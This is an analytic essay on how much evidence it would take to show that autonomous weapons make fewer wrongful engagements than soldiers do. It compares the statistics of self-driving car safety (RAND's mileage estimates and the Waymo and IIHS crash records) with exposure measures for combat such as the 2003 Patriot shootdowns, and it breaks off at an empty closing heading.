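# How much evidence would show that autonomous weapons target more safely than people: road miles and combat engagements compared

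## The claim that machines can target better than people, and what it takes to test it

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without a person approving each attack. One existing example is the Phalanx gun on American warships, which searches for incoming missiles, tracks them and fires by itself. Operators have less control over what is attacked by the Harpy, an Israeli drone that circles over an area and then dives into its target. Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, explains in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026) that a crew can launch it without knowing where any target is. The Harpy searches for radar emissions, compares them with a stored library of hostile air-defence signals and dives on a match, breaking off if the radar stops transmitting. People decided beforehand that enemy radars were fair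 targets, but nobody chose the particular radar it attacks.

Some supporters of autonomous weapons argue that these weapons could one day kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, much as supporters of self-driving cars expect fewer deaths on the road. Both claims are about error rates, so testing them requires counting how often errors occur. The RAND Corporation, an American research institute, estimated that testing the claim for cars would take hundreds of millions to billions of miles of driving. For weapons, the natural unit to count is the engagement, meaning one decision to attack a target and the attack that follows.

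### Selecting a target and proposing one

*Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the U.S. Department of Defense directive that governs American weapons of this sort, defines them in nearly the same way as above. It covers weapons that an operator supervises and could stop, as long as they can select and attack targets without further input. It excludes weapons that attack only the individual targets, or the specific group of targets, that an operator has picked. Under the directive, a particular formation of tanks counts as a specific group, but a model of tank does not.

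The chair of the UN expert group on these weapons made much the same distinction in September 2026, according to the UN's automatic transcript of the session. A system counts as autonomous if people name only a category of target and the system works out which objects within it to attack. For example, an operator who sends a munition against any tank in a valley leaves the choice of target to the machine, which is not the case if the operator sends it against a particular column of tanks.

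Software that only proposes targets to people is not an autonomous weapon. It may scan images, flag vehicles and rank them, but a person still selects the target. For this reason, Sari, in the Lieber Institute article, treats selection without human intervention as the core of the definition.

Human review of a program's suggested targets also affects what the strike record can show. If an analyst rejects half of the suggestions, the strikes that follow show how well the analyst and program perform together, but not what the program would have done alone. In practice, this review can be minimal. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (Firlej and Taeihagh, 2020) quotes an American delegation to the UN talks, which said that operators who are "only reflexively pressing a button" to approve recommended strikes exercise little judgment, if any. Their strike record would be closer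 to a record of the machine's own performance, though an outsider would struggle to know how close.

Governments are still arguing about how to define autonomous weapons. Tan (2026) wrote in July, in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, that no one can agree on what the term means. The UN group adopted a report on 4 September, and its working characterization depends on what a system can do, regardless of what it was built to do (EJIL: Talk!, *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, 2026). In November, the UN arms conference that received the group's work did not agree on a treaty mandate because the United States and Russia opposed one (Jurist, *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons*, 2026). So no treaty on these weapons sets an error rate they must meet.

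### Arkin's argument

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, has made the case for the machines at length. In his 2010 journal article *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, he was convinced that robots "can perform more ethically than human soldiers are capable of performing", though he did not expect them to behave perfectly in battle.

Many of Arkin's reasons concern how people behave under fire. A robot need not protect itself, so it can hold its fire when a target's identity is uncertain. It need not be subject to anger, fear or "scenario fulfillment", the habit of bending new information to fit a story one already believes. Arkin mentions this habit as a likely factor when the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. A robot's sensors may eventually be better than human senses, and it can combine more sources of information before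 firing. Arkin also thought that a robot working alongside soldiers could report what they do, and that its presence alone might improve their conduct.

As evidence of human conduct, he cited a survey of American soldiers and marines in Iraq by the US Surgeon General's Office. About 10% reported mistreating noncombatants, defined as needlessly damaging property or hitting or kicking someone. Only 47% of the soldiers and 38% of the marines agreed that noncombatants deserve dignity and respect. Troops with high levels of anger were about twice as likely to mistreat noncombatants.

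These numbers are grim, and they support Arkin's view that there is room for improvement, but they are not an error rate for targeting. None of the findings he lists gives the number of attacks these troops made, or how many were wrongful engagements, meaning attacks on a person or object that was not a lawful and intended target. A marine who kicks a bystander has done wrong, but only an act like shooting the wrong driver has a counterpart in a machine's targeting record. The survey makes it plausible that a calm machine could do better, but it doesn't show by how much, or whether the machine's own kinds of mistake would cancel the gain.

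In his 2013 essay *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin wrote that better-than-human performance was attainable in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily". His laboratory had tested a prototype in simulation. He supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology met international standards.

He also set the condition that the robot do better without losing effectiveness in its mission. A robot that never fires commits no wrongful engagements but is useless, so a low error count means little unless we also know how many legitimate targets the robot passed up to achieve it. The U.S. Department of Defense makes the same allowance in its directive, which does not take minimizing failures to mean never attacking.

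Arkin's 2013 essay mentions self-driving cars only in passing, alongside submarines and space stations, to show that a machine may be possible even when people say it isn't. In *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*, Dombrovszki (2021) presses the comparison much harder, accusing philosophers of a double standard for condemning autonomous weapons while welcoming self-driving cars that raise nearly the same problems. Firlej and Taeihagh describe a similar split in public debate, where fear dominates discussion of weapons and hope dominates discussion of cars.

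Dombrovszki doubts that telling combatants from civilians is harder than driving through a city, where a car has to respond to a police officer's hand signals and to pedestrians in places they should not be. He admits that this is speculation and says that whether self-driving cars and autonomous weapons would reduce harm is an empirical question. That seems right, but it may be practical to answer the question for only one of them.

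### Many roads, few wars

Robert J. Marks, an engineer at Baylor University, wrote in Mind Matters' *Autonomous AI in War* that there are plenty of roads on which to test a car, but "there are not a lot of wars available" in which to test a weapon. Marks wants autonomous weapons developed as a deterrent, and he thinks simple ones need little testing. A land mine, for example, explodes when something presses on it, and whoever buried it knows nearly everything it can do. He worries about complicated systems. A car company can send its cars over long distances on a schedule, in peacetime, with a person on board to take over. Hardly anyone is trying to make the car crash, whereas an enemy will look for whatever the weapon's designers failed to consider.

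Dombrovszki concedes in a footnote that camouflage and mimicry are normal on a battlefield, but he says everyone there has an interest in a clear division between combatants and civilians. This seems too optimistic, and his own article lists guerrillas without uniforms among the hard cases.

The evidence should be counted in engagements rather than wars, since one war can contain thousands of engagements. If engagements behaved like rolls of a die, a single war might supply enough data. How many engagements would be enough depends on some statistics that are easiest to see with dice.

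### Rates, luck and dice

A rate is the number of events divided by the opportunities for them, which are called the exposure. For road deaths, the exposure is usually miles driven. For sixes on a die, it is the number of rolls. A fair die averages one six in every six rolls, but sixty rolls will often give eight sixes or thirteen instead of ten, so anyone judging a die by its sixes has to allow for luck.

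For events that are rare and independent, so that one occurrence makes the next neither likelier nor less likely, the usual description of luck is the Poisson model. It needs one number, the expected count, which is the rate multiplied by the exposure. If the expected count is λ, the chance of seeing exactly *k* events is:

λ^*k* × e^(−λ) / *k*!

When three dice are thrown together, a triple six turns up on average once in 216 throws, so the expected number in 648 throws is three. There is a 22% chance of exactly three, a 15% chance of one and a 5% chance of none. The count of such rare events typically varies by about the square root of the expected number. If three are expected, the count varies by nearly two, which is more than half of the expected number. If a hundred are expected, it varies by about ten, or a tenth. The precision of an estimated error rate therefore depends on how many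 errors are observed, and rare errors take a lot of driving or fighting to accumulate.

Suppose a gambler says that a certain die shows fewer sixes than a fair one. The gambler's die stands for the machine, the fair die for human soldiers, and a six for a wrongful engagement. (The rates are illustrations, not estimates of how often soldiers err.) A doubter thinks the gambler's die shows sixes at least as often as a fair one. Statisticians call this the null hypothesis, and they test it by checking whether the rolls would be too surprising if it were true.

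A fair die goes ten rolls without a six 16% of the time, but seventeen rolls without a six only 4.5% of the time. So a doubter who holds out for seventeen will wrongly side with the gambler in fewer than one in twenty tests of a fair die, which is a confidence level of 95%. This does not mean there is a 95% chance that this particular die is loaded, because that also depends on how plausible the gambler's story was to begin with.

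The test can go wrong by mistaking a fair die for a loaded one, or by dismissing a die that really is loaded. Suppose the gambler is telling the truth, and the die shows a six once in twelve rolls on average, half as often as a fair one. It will get through seventeen rolls without a six only 23% of the time. The test protects the doubter well, but an honest gambler will fail it more than three times out of four.

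A test's power is the chance that it detects a real difference of a given size, and a common target is 80%. To reach that, the tester has to roll the die more times and allow some sixes. If the tester rolls 100 times and accepts the gambler's claim when there are ten sixes or fewer, a fair die passes 4% of the time and a die that rolls sixes half as often passes 79% of the time.

The number of rolls needed depends heavily on the effect size, which is how much lower the machine's true error rate is than the human one. In the example it was 50%. If the die shows only 20% fewer sixes than a fair one, a hundred rolls are far too few, and the tester needs about 730. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of rolls. A finding of "no significant difference" may therefore mean that the machine is no better than people or that the test was too short.

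All of this assumes that dice have no memory and that every roll is like every other. Engagements may well fail on both counts.

### Below a ceiling, no worse than people, better than people

The claims that a weapon is safe enough, that it is no worse than a soldier, and that it is better than a soldier are separate hypotheses, although they can sound like the same claim. Data that establish one may not establish the others.

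A ceiling claim puts the error rate below a fixed figure, so it can be tested without human participants. If the ceiling is one error in 216 throws, the chance of a triple six with three dice, then 648 throws without an error are enough to support the claim at 95% confidence. This number comes from the zero-failure bound, which is about three divided by the ceiling rate. American policy is closest to this kind of claim. The U.S. Department of Defense wants the probability of unintended engagements reduced "to acceptable levels" and charges a senior official with overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but its directive gives no figure.

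Non-inferiority is the claim that the machine is worse than people by no more than a set margin, say 20%. Drug trials use the same idea, since a cheaper or gentler drug can be worth having if it works about as well as the old one. A machine that makes 10% more errors than people can still meet a 20% margin.

Superiority is the claim that the machine's error rate is lower than the human one. Arkin tends not to separate it from non-inferiority, as when he asks in his 2010 article whether robots can obey the laws of war "as well or better than our soldiers". Mary Cummings, a robotics professor and former navy pilot, proposes in Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019) that experts certify such weapons before use, and she explicitly asks for superiority.

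The dice give a feel for the relative cost. Suppose the machine's die really does show 20% fewer sixes than a fair one, and the tester wants 95% confidence and 80% power. The standard approximations give these figures, again for illustration only:

| What the tester wants to show | Rolls needed |
|---|---|
| Sixes come up less than once in four rolls (a fixed ceiling) | about 75 |
| Sixes are less than 20% more common than on a fair die (non-inferiority) | about 200 |
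| Sixes are rarer than on a fair die (superiority) | about 730 |
| Sixes are rarer than on another die whose rate nobody knows (superiority) | about 1,400 of each die |

Showing non-inferiority takes fewer trials than showing superiority because the margin widens the gap to detect. If a die is 20% better than a fair one, a test that only has to show it is not 20% worse has a gap twice as wide to detect and needs roughly a quarter of the rolls.

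Only the last row resembles war. The chance that a fair die shows a six is known in advance, but the human baseline has to be estimated. This baseline is the error rate of people doing the same task under the same conditions, measured in the same way. Estimating it requires counting errors, and that count is also subject to chance. With two uncertain rates instead of one, the total number of rolls needed rises about fourfold.

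The order in the table depends on the ceiling and on the size of the machine's advantage. Showing that a machine meets a ceiling of one error in a million engagements would take far more evidence than showing that it beats people who err once in a hundred, and tests could show fairly quickly that a machine with a tenth of the human error rate is superior. But when the machine's advantage is modest and the ceiling is not extreme, superiority usually takes the most evidence of the three claims.

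## Self-driving cars: the miles required and the miles driven

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, estimated how many miles self-driving cars would have to drive before their safety could be compared with that of human drivers. The cars were still a research project at the time. Google's 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, none of them fatal. That was too few miles for researchers to tell whether the fleet injured fewer people than human drivers did.

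The paper's human baseline comes from national statistics. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. That is a fatality rate *H* of 0.0000000109 per mile.

### Three calculations

Take a car that never kills anyone. If its true rate were as high as *H*, the chance of its driving *n* miles without a death would be (1 − *H*)^*n*. The tester wants that chance to be no more than 5%, which gives:

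*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *H*) ≈ 3 / *H* ≈ 275 million miles

This is the zero-failure bound again. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover the distance. Covering it without a failure would support a claim that the car's rate is below the human one, but would not show how far below.

Real cars will sometimes kill people, so they also worked out how many miles it takes to measure a death rate to within 20%. If *x* deaths occur, a 95% confidence interval reaches about 1.96 × √*x* to either side. For that to equal a fifth of *x*:

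*x* = (1.96 / 0.2)² ≈ 96 deaths

A good estimate of the death rate requires 96 deaths. At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the same fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to record that many, which would take 400 years.

Showing that the car is better than people takes longer still. Suppose its true rate λ is 20% below the human one, or 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles. Then the distance is:

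*n* = λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) / (*H* − λ))² ≈ 11 billion miles

The 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, and the 0.842 sets the power at 80%. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would kill about 124 people and a car that is 20% safer would kill about 99. That gap is about two and a half times the typical random variation. Without the 0.842, the required distance drops to 5 billion miles, but a car that really is 20% safer would then fail the test half the time.

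For a car only 5% safer, the formula gives 215 billion miles, which Kalra and Paddock called "almost ludicrous". Their 100 cars would need nearly 10,000 years to drive that far.

### A much safer car needs far fewer miles

These distances depend mostly on how much better the car is. If *A* is the improvement, so that 20% is 0.2, the formula simplifies to:

*n* ≈ 6.2 × (1 − *A*) / (*A*² × *H*)

The miles required grow for small improvements, just as the dice rolls did. When *A* is large, the required distance falls sharply, and at some point the formula stops working.

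The problem is the normal approximation, which replaces the skewed Poisson distribution with a symmetrical bell curve. Kalra and Paddock recommended it only where the expected number of failures is above 30. Their 20% example, with 99 expected deaths, meets that condition. For a car 80% safer, the formula gives 177 million miles, over which the car would kill 0.4 people on average and human drivers 1.9. A bell curve centred on 0.4 puts more than a quarter of its area below zero deaths. Human drivers would also cover that distance without a death about 15% of the time, so even if the car killed no one, the result would not give 95% confidence that it was safer than they are.

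The remedy is to use the Poisson formula directly. Over 578 million miles, human drivers would cause 6.3 deaths on average, and would cause two or fewer only 5% of the time. A car 80% safer would cause 1.3 on average, and would cause two or fewer 87% of the time. So a test of about 580 million miles is enough if the tester passes cars that cause up to two deaths. If the limit is one death, the test needs fewer miles, but the safer car's chance of passing drops to 75%.

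The improvements in this table are illustrations. The human rate is RAND's, with 95% confidence and at least 80% power.

| How much safer the car really is | Miles by RAND's formula | Miles by exact Poisson calculation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 215 billion | about 220 billion |
| 20% | 11 billion | about 13 billion |
| 50% | 1.1 billion | about 1.8 billion |
| 80% | 177 million | about 580 million |
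| 95% | 31 million | 275 million |

In the last row, the zero-failure test is enough by itself. A car 95% safer than people has about an 86% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. The chance is 55% for a car 80% safer, 9% for a car 20% safer, and 5% for a car no safer than people.

RAND's estimate of 11 billion miles is therefore sound for a car that is slightly safer than a human driver. In 2016 nobody knew whether self-driving cars would be slightly safer or much safer.

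Kalra and Paddock also assumed a fleet of 100 cars, which was larger than any they knew of. In June 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). That month Waymo (2026) said it was driving more than 4 million miles a week. At that pace, 275 million miles would take about 16 months, and 11 billion would take more than 50 years.

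The required distance also depends on the human death rate, which fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013 and has stayed between about 1.1 and 1.4 since 2014, according to *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026). At 1.4, the required distance without a death falls to 214 million miles. Bayesian methods, which take prior knowledge into account, can reduce it further.

### The record through June 2026

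Waymo runs taxis with nobody in the driver's seat. Its latest figures, announced on 24 September (Waymo, 2026), cover 271.3 million driverless miles through the end of June in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Waymo compares its crashes with those it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same places. It counts every crash in which something touched its car, whoever was at fault.

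By that comparison, its cars had 55 fewer crashes causing serious injury or death, a reduction of 95%. The percentages imply about three such crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. Its cars also had 82% fewer crashes causing any injury, roughly 180 instead of about 1,020, and 82% fewer crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle.

Luck can't explain a gap of three against 58. If the cars were no better than people, the chance of a count this low would be less than one in a billion billion. Any serious doubt has to be about whether the two figures are accurate or what the comparison means.

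The reduction varies by crash type. The cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with an expected 404. They had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. A careful driver can avoid hitting the car ahead but has less control over being hit from behind.

*Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (Understanding AI, 2026) examines 78 driverless Waymo crashes from August 2025 to March 2026 that caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. The only crash in which a moving Waymo hit somebody and could plausibly share the blame involved a child near a school in Santa Monica. Most of Waymo's apparent mistakes involved stopping in the wrong place.

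The companies write these crash descriptions themselves, so the descriptions call for some caution. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to identify from the descriptions which vehicle had struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as such in only seven of them. Jang attributes this to the influence of the operator's framing on the model, and a human reader might be influenced in the same way. The injury totals don't have this weakness because they are counted regardless of fault.

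### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American car insurers, made its own comparison in July 2026. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) started from the crash reports that companies must send to the federal road safety agency, and found 977 separate incidents from July 2021 to December 2024. They excluded about a quarter because the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or the incident was not what one would call a crash, such as a parking gate's arm coming down on the car.

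That left 736 incidents, most of them trivial. Human drivers rarely report a scraped bumper to the police, so counting every scrape against the self-driving cars would have been unfair. The researchers read each description and asked whether a reasonable person would have reported the incident. They answered yes or maybe for 22% of them.

Only Waymo published its mileage, so it is the only company with a crash rate. Its driverless cars had 64 reportable crashes in about 50 million miles, or 1.28 per million miles, while human drivers in the same areas had 4.06. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, with a 95% confidence interval from 60% to 75%. Its rate of injury crashes was 81% lower, and its cars ran into the vehicle ahead 91% less often.

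Waymo's overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 35% lower in San Francisco and 3% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. Its estimated rate of crashes with cyclists was 19% higher than the human rate, but that estimate rested on three crashes, and the interval ran from 62% below the human rate to nearly four times it. Fifty million miles can be enough to show whether the cars crash less overall, but too few to show it for every city and type of crash.

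IIHS did not have to trust Waymo's choice of crashes or its human baseline. It did have to trust Waymo's mileage.

### Objections and replies

The human baseline is the easiest part of the comparison to get wrong. Waymo expects human drivers in San Francisco to have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues found 1.27. Part of the difference arises because Waymo multiplies the human figure by about 1.5 to account for the roughly 32% of injury crashes that are never reported to the police. This correction explains nearly all of the difference between the studies in Phoenix and Los Angeles, but in San Francisco Waymo's figure is still more than three times as high after allowing for it. The remaining difference probably comes from geography, because Teoh and colleagues used the whole urban area, while Waymo gave more weight to the streets where its cars drive most.

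Weighting by location is reasonable, because a taxi in a dense city centre faces more hazards than a car in a suburb. But the result can depend heavily on this choice, which most readers will never notice. The conclusion holds even under a harsh comparison. Waymo's rate in San Francisco, 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, is still 47% below the lower human figure. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the reduction across all five areas is about 74% instead of 82%.

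Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures. A taxi on its way to a passenger has nobody inside to hurt, and in the IIHS sample 31 of the 64 cars were empty. Jang estimated that empty cars account for about 42% of the apparent difference between automated and human driving in the share of crashes that cause injury. The estimate doesn't cover how often cars crash. Waymo replies that crashes in which an airbag fired also fell by 82%, which seems a good answer because airbags fire whether or not anybody is in the seat.

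Freeways are missing from both comparisons. IIHS left them out because Waymo's driverless cars did not use them during the study period, though 22% of reported human crashes happened on them. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles to compare. Its cars also drive in almost no snow, and Quartz (2026) reported analysts' concern that they travel only on urban roads the company has mapped in advance. Excluding the same roads from the human data makes the comparison fair, but the results for city streets in mild weather don't extend to freeways in heavy snow.

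In October 2025, a routing error sent a Waymo onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge, where it stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV swerved around it and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. Nothing touched the Waymo, so the company's comparison excludes the crash. Police records also leave out human drivers' involvement in crashes when nothing touched their vehicles, and counting such crashes for only one side would distort the result. But the comparison therefore misses crashes that either kind of driver causes without contact.

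A more basic objection is that the cars have human help. Cummings (2026), in *What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, writes that remote workers interpret scenes for the cars or take control of them. She concludes that claims that AI drives better than people are false, because "all self-driving is human-assisted driving". Waymo replies that its remote staff give a car extra information in unusual situations, and that an outside audit found this consistent with industry practice.

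Cummings is right that the safety record reflects the cars and their remote helpers together. A city deciding whether to allow the taxis doesn't need to separate the two, since the helpers come with the service. Finding out how the software would drive alone would require crash rates with and without help. But the federal reports don't distinguish a remote worker who steers from one who gives advice, and Jang found that companies fill in the form differently. Waymo enters "none" as the operator of its driverless cars, whereas its former competitor Cruise entered a remote operator. Cummings thinks separating the software from its helpers matters even more for weapons, which move too fast for people to oversee them meaningfully.

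She also notes that in half of self-driving cars' California crashes in 2023, another vehicle hit them from behind, compared with about 30% of human crashes. She attributes this to the cars braking suddenly for obstacles that did not exist. But the share also rises when a car hits others less often, even if it is hit no more often itself. Per mile, Teoh and colleagues estimated that other drivers hit Waymos from behind 40% less often than they hit human-driven cars, though the interval just includes no difference. The cars may brake for nonexistent obstacles and still have fewer rear-end crashes overall.

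Waymo's software also keeps changing. The June recall followed several incidents in which Waymos drove past ramp closures into construction sites, and an earlier one involved cars passing stopped school buses. Software versions no longer in use drove much of the 271 million miles. Waymo answers that pooling versions is normal in vehicle safety research, that splitting the data would weaken every statistical test, and that each release gets its own safety review.

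Each of Waymo's published totals includes all the earlier miles, so a steady 82% reduction in injury crashes can hide a bad software release, at least for a while. Subtracting the March 2026 totals from the June ones gives a rough result for the newest quarter alone, between about 80% and 86% fewer injury crashes. The spring 2026 software was apparently about as good as the average of earlier versions, but that is weak evidence of how safe the next version will be.

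### Deaths

The original question was about deaths, and here the record is thin. Waymo does not publish a separate count of them. News reports describe at least three fatal crashes involving its driverless cars:

- On 19 January 2025 in San Francisco, an empty Waymo had stopped at a red light when a human-driven SUV hit the queue at high speed. The pile-up killed one person, according to Understanding AI's *After 50 million miles, Waymos crash a lot less than human drivers*, which calls it the first fatal crash involving a fully driverless vehicle.
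- In September 2025 in Tempe, Arizona, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, and then another car hit the rider. Understanding AI's *Very few of Waymo's most serious crashes were Waymo's fault* cites a former Waymo adviser who thought the car was apparently not to blame.
- In August 2026 in Dallas, another vehicle struck a pedestrian and threw him into the path of an empty Waymo, as Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reported from police and company accounts.

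None of these crashes looks like the Waymo's fault. That makes no difference to the statistics, because the human baseline also includes drivers who were hit by someone else at a red light.

The Dallas crash happened after June and outside the five areas, so two known fatal crashes remain to compare with the 271.3 million miles. At RAND's rate, human drivers would have had about three deaths over that distance, but that rate counts people killed, and a fair comparison counts vehicles in fatal crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then collide, there has been one crash in 200 miles, yet each driver has had a crash in 100. A fleet that shares the road with other people's cars should be compared with the second kind of rate. Teoh and colleagues found 4,895 vehicles in fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles of human driving, or 2.2 per 100 million miles.

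At that rate, human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over Waymo's distance, and two or fewer about 6% of the time. This just misses the usual 95% standard. If news reports missed one fatal crash, the 6% becomes 15%. The rate of 2.2 may also be too high for the slow streets where Waymo does much of its driving. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS sample happened where the speed limit was 25 miles per hour or less, compared with 8% of the human ones. Waymo had no fatal crashes over the 50 million miles that IIHS studied, but human drivers would also have had none about a third of the time.

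The crash record alone is not yet enough to show that self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do. Waymo agrees that it has not driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The case that self-driving cars kill fewer people than human drivers do rests on surrogate measures, which are more frequent events used in place of deaths. Americans report about 70 injuries for every road death. Kalra and Paddock calculated that showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for injuries and 11 billion for deaths.

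Injury crashes are a useful surrogate for fatal crashes only if the two rates rise and fall together, and there are good reasons to expect that here. A self-driving car has no driver who could be drunk, and alcohol is a factor in about 41% of fatal crashes. The cars are also built to keep to the speed limit. Waymo's advantage over human drivers is larger for serious injury crashes (95%) than for all injury crashes (82%). The company has also simulated its software in fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver.

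The few deaths so far fit this less well. Waymo's serious category includes deaths, so the two known fatal crashes are presumably among its three serious ones. For human drivers, about one serious crash in ten appears to be fatal, based on the IIHS rate for fatal crashes and Waymo's benchmark for serious ones. Three crashes are far too few to support a conclusion, but a high proportion of deaths would be expected if the software eliminated its own errors and remained exposed to other people's worst ones. In both fatal crashes, somebody ran into stopped or slowing traffic from behind, the kind of crash where Waymo's advantage is smallest. People would have had six fatal crashes where Waymo had two, a reduction of about two-thirds, which would be excellent but is well below 95%.

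### What made the comparison possible

The injury comparison is about as convincing as this kind of evidence gets. It depended on six conditions, several of which other robotaxi companies don't meet.

- Somebody knows how far the cars drove. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and no national rule makes its competitors do the same. Teoh and colleagues had 50 Cruise crashes that were possibly serious enough to report to the police, and could not turn them into a rate.
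- Companies must report their crashes. American regulators have required this since 2021. In China, Apollo Go had driven more than 118 million driverless miles by February 2026, according to Understanding AI, but the government releases no crash data. There the exposure is public and the errors are not.
- There is a measured human baseline. Police records and traffic surveys cover billions of human miles in the same cities, so chance in the human figure hardly matters. Waymo tested this with an earlier set of airbag crashes and found that any human sample above about 100 million miles gave nearly the same confidence interval. The remaining uncertainty is about matching the streets and allowing for crashes that nobody reported, which researchers have at least estimated.
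- Conditions are fairly stable. Next month's traffic in Phoenix will look much like last month's, and the cars face no enemy. Most crashes are also separate events. There are exceptions, as when Apollo Go's cars stopped all over Wuhan in April 2026 and several crashes seem to have followed from the one failure.
- The effect is large. If Waymo's cars had only 20% fewer serious-injury crashes than people, showing it would take roughly 670 million miles, more than twice what they have driven. With a 95% reduction, about 14 million miles would probably have been enough.
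- A usable surrogate exists. Injury crashes are bad enough to matter in themselves, and they come from the same kind of event as deaths, a collision. Over Waymo's 271.3 million miles, human drivers would have had about a thousand of them and about six fatal crashes.

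## What to count in combat: exposure, errors and severity

Miles are a suitable measure of exposure for cars because a crash is possible on every mile of public road, and an odometer records miles the same way whoever is driving. Combat has no equivalent unit. A soldier may patrol for a month without seeing anyone who needs a closer look, and then have to judge twenty strangers in an hour. Each of those judgments could lead to a wrongful engagement, but no instrument records how many a soldier makes.

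Engagements are the obvious substitute for road miles, since armies keep records of their attacks, but a count of engagements leaves out every occasion when someone looked at a farmer and rightly held fire. Mileage includes the comparable occasions when a driver passes a pedestrian safely.

Shots fired and hours on patrol are easy to count, but three missiles fired at one aircraft may reflect a single decision, and an hour at a desert outpost offers fewer chances for error than an hour at a city checkpoint. A count of targets assessed would include the times when nobody fired. Software can log every object it assesses, but a soldier glancing down a street can't say how many people he has assessed. The closest equivalent to a road mile is probably a friendly or civilian object passing through the weapon's field of view, because each one is an opportunity for a wrongful engagement whether or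 not the weapon fires.

Published military figures tend to use looser units. In the campaign against Islamic State, a "strike" meant one or more engagements in roughly the same place that produced a single effect, according to U.S. Central Command's *CJTF-OIR Strike Summary April 7- 20, 2019* (2019). A strike could be one bomb on one vehicle or dozens of weapons on a compound. From April 7 to 20, there were 18 strikes made up of 36 engagements, and the command did not publish the number of bombs.

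### Two shootdowns and five error rates

The Patriot is an American air-defence system that tracks missiles and aircraft by radar and fires interceptors at them. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two allied aircraft and killed three crew members. Hawley (2007) explains in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* that the units had mistaken a British Tornado for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and an American F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust its software. The Patriot's record therefore reflects the combined performance of the software and its crews.

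Hawley counts 11 engagements by American Patriot units, nine of them against enemy ballistic missiles. *Air Defense* (2003), from the military news site StrategyPage, reports 22 missiles fired. The Defense Science Board gives 41,000 coalition flights over 30 days and about 60 Patriot fire units, each of which can fight on its own. If every flight had passed within view of every unit, there would have been about 2.5 million sightings of friendly aircraft, and the board itself refers to millions.

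| Exposure | Amount | Wrongful engagements |
|---|---|---|
| Engagements | 11 | 1 in 5.5 (18%) |
| Missiles fired | 22 | 1 in 11 |
| Days on duty, summed over all units | 1,800 | 1 in 900 |
| Coalition flights | 41,000 | 1 in 20,500 |
| Possible sightings of friendly aircraft | up to 2.5 million | 1 in 1.2 million |

The highest rate is more than 200,000 times the lowest, though both are based on the same two mistakes. Chance creates much less uncertainty, since the 95% confidence interval for the expected count, given two events, runs from about 0.24 to 7.2, a factor of 30.

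Hawley calls the 18% rate unacceptable. The Defense Science Board points out that with millions of possible sightings, even very unlikely failures could bring down a friendly aircraft. Both points are reasonable because they concern different risks. An officer watching a Patriot prepare to fire wants to know how often it is wrong when it fires, while a pilot flying home wants to know the risk per flight.

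The error rate per engagement has a serious defect as a way to compare machines with people, because it depends on how much the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired ninety ballistic missiles instead of nine, and the Patriots had engaged them all and made the same two mistakes, the rate would have been 2% instead of 18%, even though the Patriots would have been no better at recognizing a Tornado. When friendly aircraft vastly outnumber enemy missiles, even a good weapon can have a high error rate per engagement. A hypothetical weapon that mistakes one friendly flight in 10,000 for a missile would attack about four friendly aircraft over 41,000 flights. If it also engaged nine enemy missiles, almost a third of its engagements would be mistakes.

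The rate per sighting avoids this problem, but adding easy cases makes it look better for people and machines alike. Most of the 2.5 million possible sightings would have been easy cases, such as an aircraft flying high and far away. It would be fairer to group the friendly objects by difficulty and compare people and machines within each group.

Error rates for the two sides must also be measured against the same kind of exposure. The Defense Science Board describes a third mistake in that war, when an American pilot fired on a Patriot battery after taking it for an enemy missile site. Comparing one error in 41,000 flights for aircraft with two in 11 engagements for the Patriots would be misleading, because most of those flights never came near a Patriot battery.

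### Arguments that turned on the exposure

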